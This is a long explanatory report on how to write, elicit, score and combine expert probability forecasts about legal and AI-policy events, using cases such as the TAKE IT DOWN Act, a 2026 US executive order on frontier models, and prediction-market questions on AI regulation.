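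Choosing a reference class before looking up its base rate makes it harder to pick one that supports a preferred forecast. An advocate who wanted SB 1047 to pass could have cited Newsom's 14% veto rate in good faith, and an opponent could have cited a handful of bills that the technology industry had helped defeat. If both had first written down their criteria for a similar past bill, a client could have compared the criteria and asked for a count of the bills that met both sets.

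## How should a forecasting question about law or policy be written?

An expert's probability can change with the wording of a question even when the event stays the same. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, found this in six studies of practising lawyers forecasting tort, custody and antitrust cases. When a case had more than two possible outcomes and the lawyers judged each one separately, their probabilities tended to add up to more than 100%. They also gave an outcome a higher probability when its description spelled out the ways it could happen. Describing ways of winning in detail made them more inclined to reject a settlement offer, and describing ways of losing in detail made them more inclined to accept it.

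Fox and Birke based their studies on support theory, which Tversky and Koehler had proposed in 1994. In this theory, people judge descriptions rather than events. Each description has some support s, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a company challenges a state AI law, and a lawyer finds 3 units of support for "the court suspends the law" and 3 for "the court does not", and so gives a suspension a 50% probability. If the question instead describes the second outcome as "the court finds that the company sued too late, that it faces no irreparable harm or that the law is probably constitutional", and the longer description doubles that outcome's support to 6, the lawyer's probability of a suspension falls to 3/9, or 33%, even though the case is the same.

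Random error could produce some of the same pattern. In the model proposed in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people's memories are noisy. If they misread a remembered case at a rate d, an event with probability p gets an average estimate of

(1 − 2d)p + d

For n outcomes that cover every possibility without overlapping, these estimates add up to 1 + (n − 2)d, where d is the error rate. The total is 100% with two outcomes, but 115% with five outcomes and a 5% error rate.

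If experts' estimates for five outcomes add up to 115%, dividing each by 1.15 brings the total to 100% but can make individual estimates less accurate. Suppose one outcome has a 60% chance and the other four have 10% each, and the average estimates are 59% for the first and 14% for each of the others. Division changes these to 51% and 12%, which moves the first estimate further from 60%. Showing experts their total and letting them decide which figures to lower is safer.

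The number of outcomes on the list also matters, because people who are unsure tend to spread their probabilities evenly. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) describes a 2003 experiment in which participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities, that the applicant would or wouldn't succeed, and 23% when it suggested a choice among all the candidates. Ding and Feldman repeated the experiment with 603 Americans and found the same effect, though weaker, and two of the original paper's other results did not replicate consistently. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, the tendency towards an even split is stronger when people know less about the subject.

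Suppose an expert believes a bill has a 10% chance, but gives an answer a fifth of the way from that belief to an even split. The answer then depends on the form:

| Outcomes on the form | Probability that the bill becomes law |
|---|---|
| Becomes law, or doesn't | 18% |
| Becomes law, or fails in one of four ways | 12% |
| Becomes law in one of four versions, or doesn't | 24% |

An organiser should therefore first ask whether the bill will become law, describing both possibilities in equal detail. The expert can then divide that probability among versions of the law, and the remainder among ways the bill could fail, so that the total is 100%. The organiser should list the main possibilities and leave out unusual ones. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment in which singling out pneumonia, an unlikely cause, lowered the probability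 people gave to death from disease. It also helps to ask half of the experts whether the bill will fail instead of whether it will become law, since the national security officials in Friedman's survey were too ready to believe whichever statement they saw.

### Turning legal words into numbers

American tax lawyers use a ladder of phrases to tell clients how likely a court is to uphold a tax position. The percentages are conventions among practitioners, and they vary somewhat:

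| Level of opinion | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| "Substantial authority" | About 40% |
| "More likely than not" | Above 50% |
| "Should" | About 70–75% |
| "Will" | About 90–95% |

Treasury regulations give a number only for "more likely than not". They place "substantial authority" somewhere below it. US intelligence agencies have a scale that covers the whole range, in a document called Intelligence Community Directive 203:

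| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Most of the error from words like "likely" arises because people use different scales. A reader who knows the writer's scale loses little accuracy. If an agency's "likely" forecasts are spread evenly between 55% and 80%, reading them all as 67.5% adds only 0.25²/12, or about 0.005, to the expected Brier score. But a client who reads "likely" as 90% when the lawyer meant 65% adds 0.25², or 0.0625, twelve times as much. Balance Legal Capital, a company that funds lawsuits, urges litigators to give percentages instead of vague phrases, though it has its own interest in them because it must decide which cases to fund.

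Even when a lawyer gives an exact percentage, it may not be the probability the client needs. A tax opinion gives the chance that a position would survive if the government challenged it, and the regulations forbid lawyers to count the chance that nobody audits the return. Suppose a "should" opinion means a 75% chance of surviving a challenge, and the chance of a challenge is 10%. If the client would fight any challenge to a ruling, the chance of losing is 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5%. Similarly, a memo saying that a product "should" comply with an AI law doesn't give the probability of a fine, because that also depends on how likely the regulator is to act.

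The tax phrases are also minimums. "More likely than not" could mean 51% or 69%, and a client who needs that level of opinion to protect against penalties has little reason to pay for a more exact answer.

A lawyer's probability estimate may also reflect how that lawyer would decide the case. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It* (Belitz, Engert and Michl) models a dispute in which judges and lawyers all make random errors about what the law requires. The model implies that lawyers will often give widely differing probabilities, each closely tied to the lawyer's own view of the case. A client could therefore ask "How would you decide this?" before asking "What will the court do?" If the lawyer's forecast always matches the lawyer's own view, the client has learned more about that view than about the court.

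Converting a memo into a single number also discards its assumptions and reasoning. The client should keep the memo, because an expert who estimated 70% assuming a June hearing needs to revise that estimate if the judge postpones the hearing.

### Did the TAKE IT DOWN Act regulate AI?

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a federal AI law in 2025, on which the crowd finished at 1%, had unusually detailed resolution criteria, but they still left room for argument. They required both chambers to pass a bill, and then either the president to sign it or Congress to override a veto. They did not cover a bill that becomes law without a signature, which happens if the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session.

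To qualify, a law had to target AI specifically, use a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and create binding requirements, for example through mandatory safety standards, prohibited uses or an enforcement mechanism. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws didn't count. The question's title also covered laws that authorise regulation, but a law that only allowed an agency to write AI rules later might not have created a binding requirement itself.

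The TAKE IT DOWN Act was the hardest case. This law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI, and requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Congress had already passed it when the organisers wrote the question, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Set against the criteria, it looks like this:

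| Criterion | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|
| Names AI or a similar term | Yes, in its definition of a fake image |
| Creates binding requirements | Yes, a criminal ban and a duty to remove images |
| Targets AI's capabilities, processes or risks | Arguable, because it also covers real images and fakes made without AI |

The criteria alone could support a "yes", but the organisers had written in the background text that the act dealt with the publication of content and so did not directly regulate AI systems. The question resolved as "no". A forecaster who skipped the background could have correctly predicted what Congress would do and still scored badly.

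For cases that the criteria didn't fully cover, the organisers reserved the right to follow the "spirit" of the question. Forecasters therefore had to predict the organisers as well as Congress:

P(yes) = P(clear case) + P(only borderline cases) × P(organisers count one)

Suppose a forecaster in May 2025 was sure that the TAKE IT DOWN Act would become law and thought there was a 5% chance that the organisers would count it. Suppose the forecaster also gave a 2% chance that a law that clearly qualified would be enacted. The forecast should then have been 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7%. More than two thirds of that would have come from doubt about the question's wording.

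### What counts as a safety requirement?

A question in a 2026 public forecasting contest had a more carefully defined central term. In *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, Metaculus asked whether a law or executive order during 2026 would place at least one new "AI safety requirement" on a private company that develops or deploys AI models. The description, which Manifold reproduced for a market on the same question, defined this as a requirement meant to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or potential for misuse. Examples were mandatory risk assessments, safety tests, incident reports and limits on access.

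The next sentence of the definition excluded most AI bills. A requirement counted only if it applied because of a model's general capability or its classification as a general-purpose model, not because of a particular application, audience or type of content. This excluded requirements like those in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and most rules about children's chatbots. Requirements about privacy, copyright or government purchasing didn't count either.

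In May 2026, when the White House was considering a system for vetting new AI models, an automated trader on Manifold raised its estimate of the chance of "yes" to 45%, up from 12% some weeks earlier. It correctly predicted an executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). But the review is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order should not count as a "yes" because it requests a review but does not require one.

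Even if the order had been compulsory, people could have disputed whether it counted. It was aimed at models with strong hacking abilities, and the definition didn't make clear whether a rule based on one dangerous ability applies because of a model's "general capability level". The directive of 12 June that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models was compulsory and limited access, but a literal reader would exclude it because it was neither a statute nor an executive order.

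On 26 July, after the June order, the 820 forecasters on Metaculus gave the question a 21% chance of resolving yes, so they evidently did not think the order had settled the question. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described agreement in Congress as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation.

The question covers the period to the end of the year. If the whole 21% reflected a constant daily chance of a new law or order, and none had arrived by 5 December, the remaining probability would be

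1 − 0.79^(26/158) ≈ 4%

because 26 of the 158 days would be left. Doubt about the criteria doesn't shrink in this way. If 5 of the 21 points had come from the chance that Metaculus would eventually count the June order, those points would still be there in December.

Other markets on AI regulation in 2026 used different definitions. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* showed a contract that would pay out if a law prevented the use of language models for certain purposes, such as interacting with customers. The contest's definition excludes such a law. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027* showed a Polymarket contract that required a bill to be signed into law, while Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026* also counted final rules from federal agencies.

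| Event in 2026 | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Law restricting products that use language models (Solflare) | 32% | 15 March |
| AI safety bill signed into law (ClearMarket) | 9% | 3 June |
| Law or agency rule on models like Mythos 5 (Manifold) | 35% | 17 June |
| New AI safety requirement in a law or executive order (Metaculus) | 21% | 26 July |

These prices don't isolate the effect of wording, because they come from different dates and groups of traders. The Polymarket contract alone fell from 27% in April to 9% in June. Still, quoting any of these figures as "the chance of AI regulation in 2026" leaves out most of what the traders were betting on.

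### When a percentage isn't a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake with its expert panel, LEAP. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then say that each scenario best matched reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

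An expected share of votes is not a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* gives the example of two experts who both predict that 30% of panellists will choose the slow scenario. They give the same answer even though one is 51% sure of that figure and the other is 99% sure.

In an election, a candidate's expected vote share can be far from their probability of winning. A candidate with an expected vote of 52% and a standard error of two points has an 84% chance of winning, according to *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). With a standard error of four points, the chance would be 69%. Barnfield and colleagues (2025) note that nobody can convert a vote share into a precise probability without knowing its variance, and LEAP had not asked for the variance.

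Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24%

Another expert might give rapid progress no chance but expect 24% of the panel to choose it, and so would also answer 24%. Some panellists probably misread the question too, since it described the scenarios over several pages and one superforecaster later admitted to misreading it.

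After critics pointed out the error, the organisers corrected the report. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The sentence is now accurate, but the panellists' probabilities are still unknown because they never gave them.

The organisers asked about votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote of the panel would provide a result to score. They could have kept that advantage by asking for the probability that "rapid" would win more of the panel's votes than either other scenario. Questions about courts need the same care, because a lawyer who expects four of nine justices to vote against an AI law may be almost certain that the law will survive, or may think the case is close.

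### Conditions and distant dates

Many policy questions are conditional. A client might ask how likely a court is to suspend a federal AI law within a year of its passage, if Congress passes one in 2027. The organiser has to cancel such a question when its condition isn't met, so 100 questions whose conditions each have a 10% chance will yield about ten that can be scored. Experts also have little reason to think hard about a question if they expect its condition to fail, because they don't expect their answer to be checked. An organiser who wants to measure accuracy should therefore choose conditions that are likely to be met soon.

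Other questions won't have an answer for decades. In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which lets the organiser score forecasters immediately, based on how closely they predict the answers of another group of capable forecasters. If the members of each group expect the other to be well informed and honest, their best prediction of its answer is their own best estimate of the truth.

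The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement. Suppose a lawyer notices a clause that everyone else missed, and so believes an AI law has a 40% chance of being in force in 2050, but expects the other group to say 15%. The lawyer will score best by answering 15%, and the client won't learn about the clause.

When forecasters are scored against each other's forecasts, a shared mistake also looks like accuracy. Experts and superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress at the Mathematical Olympiad, with forecasts of 8.6% and 2.3% respectively. Their squared errors against the actual outcome were 0.84 and 0.95, but scoring each group against the other would have given an excellent 0.004.

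Metaculus has used a similar shortcut for AI governance. One of its questions is whether the US will mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, and in August 2025 the crowd put the chance at 35%. A second question, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), was whether that figure would be higher 11 days later, and it resolved as "no". Such questions provide scores quickly, but they test skill at predicting small movements in a crowd's opinion. If the crowd already uses all the public information, knowing Congress well gives a forecaster little advantage.

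### Rewriting a vague question

After the November 2026 midterms, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith wrote that the results "could bring a federal standard" for AI. If a forecasting question simply asked "Will the midterms bring a federal AI standard?", nobody could score it, because it has no deadline, a "standard" could be voluntary, and a new law might have passed whoever won.

Naming a particular bill would be more precise, but the bill may change. In August, a member of Congress was trying to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The act's contents could also pass under another name, as part of a larger package. It is safer to describe what the law must do:

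> Will a US federal statute become law between 1 January and 31 December 2027 that requires at least one private developer of general-purpose AI models to assess, test for, report or limit those models' safety risks?

Each of the following rules deals with a problem that has already come up:

| Rule | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|
| A signature, a veto override or the president's inaction can make the bill law, and a section of a larger law counts | RAND's criteria left out inaction |
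| The duty must be compulsory, with a penalty or other means of enforcement | The reviews in the June 2026 order are voluntary |
| The duty must apply because of a model's general or dangerous capabilities, or the computing power used to train it | The contest's definition left rules about hacking ability unclear |
| A law that orders an agency to write such rules counts, but one that only permits it to do so does not | RAND's title and criteria differed on this |
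| Executive orders, agency rules and directives to single companies do not count | The June 2026 directive limited access without a new law |
| Later repeal, delay or suspension does not change the answer | President Biden's reporting requirement lasted only until January 2025 |

The organiser should also name the judges in advance. Two lawyers who haven't made forecasts could read the official text and decide within 14 days, with a third to settle any disagreement. Before the question opens, they should test the rules on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the June order and the latest draft of the FRONTIER Act. If they disagree about any of these, the organiser should revise the rules. Careful readers can disagree about a classification, as the coders for the 2002 Supreme Court model often did.

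New doubtful cases will still turn up, and the organiser can publish rulings on them as they do. For example, the creator of a Manifold question on federal preemption ruled that a narrow clause overriding some state laws would count, even in a law that also regulated AI. An executive order would not count, and a law that overrode state rules only by implication would not either.

A company that follows state AI laws also needs to ask experts whether such a statute, if it passes, will stop states from imposing stricter duties on developers. An expert might give the statute a 20% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 30% chance of overriding stricter state laws. The chance of both is 6%, which the company should use when deciding whether to keep preparing for the state rules.

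## Which methods improve an individual expert's probabilities?

An expert can understand a well-written question and still give a poorly judged probability. Asking litigators why they might fail did little to improve their forecasts. Two minutes of training slightly improved national security officials' scores. Researchers have also tried longer training, structured comparison with past cases, and role-play. Few of these experiments involved lawyers or policy staff, and none concerned AI governance events.

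### Training

The Good Judgment Project ran the best experiment on training as part of its forecasting tournament. It randomly assigned volunteers to probability training, scenario training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes at the start of the forecasting year.

The probability course taught people to look for reference classes, to average estimates from sources such as polls and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and check that their probabilities did not add up to more than 100%. Both courses helped, but probability training helped more, so the Project kept it for the second year. These are the average Brier scores of people who worked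 alone, halved to match the 0-to-1 scale:

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Year 1, probability training | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |

Training lowered scores by 6% to 10% in every column. Timing made a bigger difference, since untrained people forecasting in a question's last week did much better than trained people in its first week. A client who can wait may therefore gain more by asking an expert after a committee vote than by paying for a training course.

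The Project repeated the experiment for two more years with courses of up to an hour. The overall improvement for people working alone was 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Each year's benefit lasted through a season of eight to ten months. It isn't clear how long it would have lasted without a refresher, because the trained group took a new course each year.

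Training improved both calibration and discrimination, so it did more than make people cautious. In the third year the organisers added lessons on politics, such as key political players and international institutions. A year later they asked trained forecasters to tick which lessons they had used in explaining each forecast. Forecasts explained with reference classes tended to score better, but those explained with the political lessons did not. Forecasters chose which lessons to use, so this doesn't prove that only the reference-class lesson works, but it suggests that policy experts, who already know about politics, should spend their training time on base rates.

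Good habits can still produce a worse score on a single question. In September 2011 the Project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed without such a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as "yes". Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone.

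All the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree and almost two thirds had postgraduate training, but the Project didn't recruit them as experts on its questions. Nikolopoulos and colleagues report preliminary evidence from a pool of 314 experts that 20 minutes of training increased the number who qualified as superforecasters. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on practising lawyers, but the 2002 Supreme Court experts neglected the base rate, which suggests that lawyers could benefit from training.

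### Feedback and practice questions

Mellers and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found good calibration among weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people betting on horse races. All three groups get clear and repeated feedback. Litigators get much less:

| | Rain forecaster | Litigator | Expert with practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outcomes | Daily | Perhaps ten a year | Five a week |
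| Usual wait | A day | Months or years | One to four weeks |
| Clarity | It rained or it didn't | Cases settle, and lawyers misremember their goals | Written criteria decide |

A litigator who finishes ten cases a year needs five years to collect 50 outcomes. An organiser could shorten this to ten weeks by giving each expert five practice questions a week. Suitable questions include whether a committee will vote on a bill by Friday, whether a state will ask for more time to answer a lawsuit, and whether an agency will publish its guidance by the legal deadline.

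The organiser should avoid questions with obvious answers. If 95% of court filings arrive on time, saying 99% adds only 0.0016 to an expert's expected Brier score, too little to notice. Saying 80% for events that happen 60% of the time adds 0.04, 25 times as much. The questions should also come from many bills, courts and agencies, so that their outcomes are mostly independent.

It is better to give feedback in batches than after each outcome, so that experts don't overreact to a single failure. After 50 questions, the organiser can show an expert how often the events they rated near 80% happened, and whether their forecasts were more accurate than simply forecasting the base rate.

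This programme is untested, and the tournament results are a reason for caution. Participants could see their Brier scores throughout the year, yet in the fourth year, returning participants were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Mellers and colleagues believe feedback helped their forecasters, but everyone received it, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it helped. Practice on committee votes may also do little to improve forecasts of a Supreme Court ruling two years away.

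### Structured analogies

Experts often compare a new dispute with an old one, but they may stop at the first comparison that supports their view. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested a more disciplined procedure. An administrator describes the dispute and lists its possible outcomes. Each expert then recalls as many similar cases as possible, rates their similarity from 0 to 10, and matches each case's result to one of the listed outcomes. The administrator, not the expert, makes the forecast by choosing the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar.

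One expert used the procedure on a disguised version of the phone company Alltel's hostile bid for a smaller rival, CenturyTel. The expert recalled three cases:

| Past case | Similarity | Matching outcome for the bid |
|---|---|---|
| A bank takeover | 8 | Takeover succeeds near the offered price |
| A merger of government agencies | 4 | Takeover succeeds at a much higher price |
| A merger of two facilities | 3 | Buyer gets only the mobile phone business |

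The rule predicted a takeover near the offered price. But Alltel bought only the mobile business, which matched the case the expert had considered least similar.

Structured analogies did better than unaided judgement on most of the eight real disputes in the study, which ranged from a nurses' pay claim to two countries close to war over a river. Experts using unaided judgement picked the right outcome 32% of the time, compared with 28% for random guessing. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and 60% when they recalled at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

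Letting the experts make the final choice reduced the benefit. The forecasts they gave after listing their analogies were right 42% of the time. In the 22 instances where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies, the forecast was right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

The experts resembled lawyers and policy analysts more than the Good Judgment volunteers did. Green and Armstrong recruited them largely through mailing lists for specialists in conflict and forecasting, and some of the disputes concerned employment or corporate takeovers. But experts with at least five years' experience in conflict management did slightly worse than the others. In a related study, Green and Armstrong found that experts' unaided forecasts were little better than those of novices. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that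 high-confidence forecasts in that study were right 28% of the time and low-confidence ones 41%. With only 103 forecasts, that gap could easily be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that the experts were more accurate when they were more confident.

The evidence for structured analogies has several weaknesses. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to methods entirely at random, and fewer people agreed to the longer task, so those who did may have been more diligent. The 60% figure comes from just 23 forecasts. The choice of rule also mattered. Four other rules that used all the analogies were right only 39% or 40% of the time. Green and Armstrong chose their main rule in advance, which makes its success more credible, but eight disputes are too few to show that it is the best.

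They also scored choices rather than probabilities. An administrator could turn the similarity ratings into probabilities by dividing each by their total. For the Alltel bid, this would give 53% to a takeover near the offered price, 27% to one at a much higher price and 20% to a sale of the mobile business. It would give 0% to the bid failing completely, but three remembered cases are too few to justify ruling that out. An expert could use the analogies to find a reference class, then count its outcomes instead of relying on memory.

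Imagining such a class doesn't seem to be enough. Green and Armstrong asked novices to imagine 100 similar disputes and say how many would end in each way. These novices' forecasts were no more accurate than those of other novices.

### Role-play

Another way to forecast a dispute is to have people act it out. Each participant reads a description and plays one of the parties, and the decision the group reaches becomes the forecast. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared this method with forecasts by experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. He used the same eight disputes, with students as the role-players:

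| Dispute | Random guess | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| Athletes threaten to strike | 25% | 18% | 57% | 60% |
| Manufacturer courts a supermarket | 33% | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| Phone company takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% | 40% |
| Investment in new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% | 59% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% | 60% |
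| Two countries and a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% | 62% |

The game theorists were right 31% of the time, the same as students who read the description and guessed. When Green combined the role-plays for each dispute, the forecast was right for seven of the eight disputes.

Ido Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, objected to an earlier version of the study that used five of these disputes, suggesting that some kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. Green then added three disputes of the kinds that game theorists had chosen to study. The game theorists did better on these, with 39% of forecasts right, but role-play still got 63%. Armstrong (2002), who was Green's collaborator, argued in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that the original design had favoured game theory.

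Green prepared his material after the disputes had ended, and for the phone company takeover he drew partly on an article written after the deal. Knowing the outcomes could have led him to include details that pushed the role-players towards them. The other forecasters read the same descriptions, but such hints may be more useful to people who act on them. A stronger test would use unresolved disputes.

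An organiser could have tried role-play to forecast the EU's talks about postponing its AI rules, with members of each group playing the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. If six of ten groups had reached a deal in time, the result would have suggested a 60% chance, with a standard error of about 15 points. But if the briefing had left out a government's main objection, all ten groups could have made the same mistake. Role-play seems less useful for forecasting a judge's ruling, because the parties don't negotiate the outcome.

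### Revising a forecast

A forecast made in January may be badly out of date by June. In the Good Judgment tournament, people who claimed to be 100% sure were right only about 70% of the time early in the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time late in it.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how 515 of the tournament's forecasters revised their probabilities over 481 questions. On average, people made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they changed their minds. The researchers divided them by how often and how far they moved, then measured their accuracy on different questions. The scores are again halved:

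| Usual revisions | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.146 | 0.001 | 0.147 |
| Large and frequent | 0.187 | 0.007 | 0.112 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.197 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.216 | 0.012 | 0.087 |

The evidence does not support asking experts to make smaller revisions. Forecasters who made small revisions tended to have better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, final scores worsened by up to 4%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, although the average gain was tiny.

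There is better evidence for revising forecasts frequently. Forecasters who did so started out no more accurate than others but ended up much more accurate. They also read more news and knew more about politics, so some of their advantage may come from effort and knowledge. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

Some small revisions are needed just because time has passed, since a forecast with a deadline should usually fall while nothing happens. If a bill has a 30% chance of becoming law within six months, spread evenly over that period, the forecast should fall to about 26% after one month and 16% after three.

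Legal news often justifies a much larger change. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where information arrives in a few decisive steps, as in clinical trials. Information about the EU postponement arrived this way. In the illustrative forecast, the provisional deal on 7 May raised the probability from 46% to 92%. An expert who never moved more than ten points at a time would have stopped at 56%. An organiser should therefore ask for a new forecast every month and after each vote, hearing or ruling, without suggesting how much to change it.

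### Getting a candid answer

All these methods assume that experts report what they believe, which the Brier score rewards only if nothing else depends on the answer. Suppose a campaigner believes a bill has a probability p of passing but gains from publicly stating a higher number q. If k is the value of moving the public forecast from 0% to 100%, measured in points of Brier score, the campaigner wants to minimise

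(q − p)² + p(1 − p) − kq

The campaigner's best answer is q = p + k/2. With p = 40% and k = 0.3, they say 55%. If the organiser triples the rewards for accuracy, the answer falls to 45%. Keeping the forecast private could reduce k to zero, because an unpublished forecast has no effect on public debate.

Anonymity alone may not achieve this. It protects an expert who fears looking foolish or annoying an employer, but a campaigner may still want to raise the panel's published average. Anonymity also can't correct a sincere bias, like the one Spamann found in law students.

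Concern for reputation can also distort forecasts in a less obvious way. Atanasov and colleagues cite research by Robert Fildes and others in which professionals adjusted the output of statistical models. Large adjustments improved the forecasts, but small ones made them worse. The professionals may have made the small adjustments partly to look competent and attentive, and a policy analyst who moves a base rate from 14% to 17% may be doing the same.

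Some experts can't answer candidly even if they want to. A lawyer who gives a 95% chance that a client's case will settle this month may reveal that confidential talks are nearly finished. If an official at the Federal Trade Commission gives a 90% chance that the agency will sue an AI company, readers may treat the number as a leak. The official may also be able to influence the decision.

Experts who have confidential information about a question should recuse themselves from it, and the form needs an option for doing so. Otherwise they may answer 50% to avoid revealing anything, and the organiser will mistake this for a real estimate. Recusal does, though, remove some of the best-informed people from the questions they know most about.

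Letting experts skip questions also complicates scoring, since an expert who skips hard questions will look more accurate. The Good Judgment tournament gave people who skipped a question the average score of others in their group when it ranked them. Atanasov and colleagues left those substitute scores out of their analysis and compared each person only with others who had answered the same question. An organiser could use the second method for recusals, which would avoid punishing experts for having a conflict or rewarding them for skipping a difficult question.

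No published experiment seems to have tested whether anonymity, recusal or private scoring makes lawyers' or policy professionals' probabilities more accurate. Several studies, including Tetlock's, have used anonymity without testing it. Green and Armstrong promised not to link predictions to individuals. The game theorists in Green's study knew he would publish their names as participants. They did no better than students, but they differed from the other groups in too many ways for the comparison to show the effect of publicity.

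Privacy could reduce accuracy if experts take less care when nobody is watching. The Canadian intelligence analysts, who had to defend their forecasts to managers, were too cautious but still very accurate. As a compromise, the organiser could know who made each forecast and show each expert their own score, but keep names from clients and the public. Experts would then get feedback and be protected from embarrassment, but they would have to trust the organiser.

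## How should several experts' probabilities be combined?

Even well-trained experts often disagree. Suppose a committee in Congress has just approved an AI bill, and five experts put its chance of becoming law at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. Their mean, or simple average, is 27%.

A client who doesn't know which expert to trust will do better on average with the mean than by picking one at random. This follows from an identity that holds for any set of probabilities and either outcome:

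experts' average Brier score = Brier score of their mean + variance of their probabilities

If the bill fails, the five experts' scores average 0.1145 and their mean forecast scores 0.0729. If it becomes law, the figures are 0.5745 and 0.5329. The difference is 0.0416 in both cases because it depends only on how much the experts disagree.

The mean of several experts' probabilities is not necessarily more accurate than the best expert's. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on new business ventures in which combining evaluators' judgments rarely improved on the best evaluator, and adding weak evaluators often made the result worse. But a client usually has to choose whose probabilities to use before finding out which expert is best.

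Averaging works because one expert's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. If each expert is typically off by e, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, the mean of n experts is typically off by

e × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

If e is 15 percentage points and the experts' errors are independent, the mean of five experts' probabilities is off by 6.7 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean is off by 11.6 points, and adding more experts cannot bring that below 10.6.

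Experts' errors will be correlated if they all relied on the same law firm's note or the same committee staffer. Shared politics has a similar effect. In Spamann's classroom experiment, polling more of the advocates for the government would not have removed their bias, but polling equal numbers from both sides would have brought the share predicting a government win to 35%, close to the justices' 40%.

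### Mean, median and odds

There are several ways to turn the panel's five probabilities into one:

| Rule | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | Experts disagree mostly because of random error |
| Median | 20% | One or two experts may be badly wrong |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | Experts have good reasons for very low or very high probabilities |
| The same, extremised with exponent 1.5 | 12% | Experts hold separate evidence and would have said 50% without it |

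The geometric mean of odds method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The odds range from 0.053 (for 5%) to 1.5 (for 60%), and the result is odds of 0.27, or a probability of 21%. Raising 0.27 to the power of 1.5 gives odds of 0.14, or a probability of 12%.

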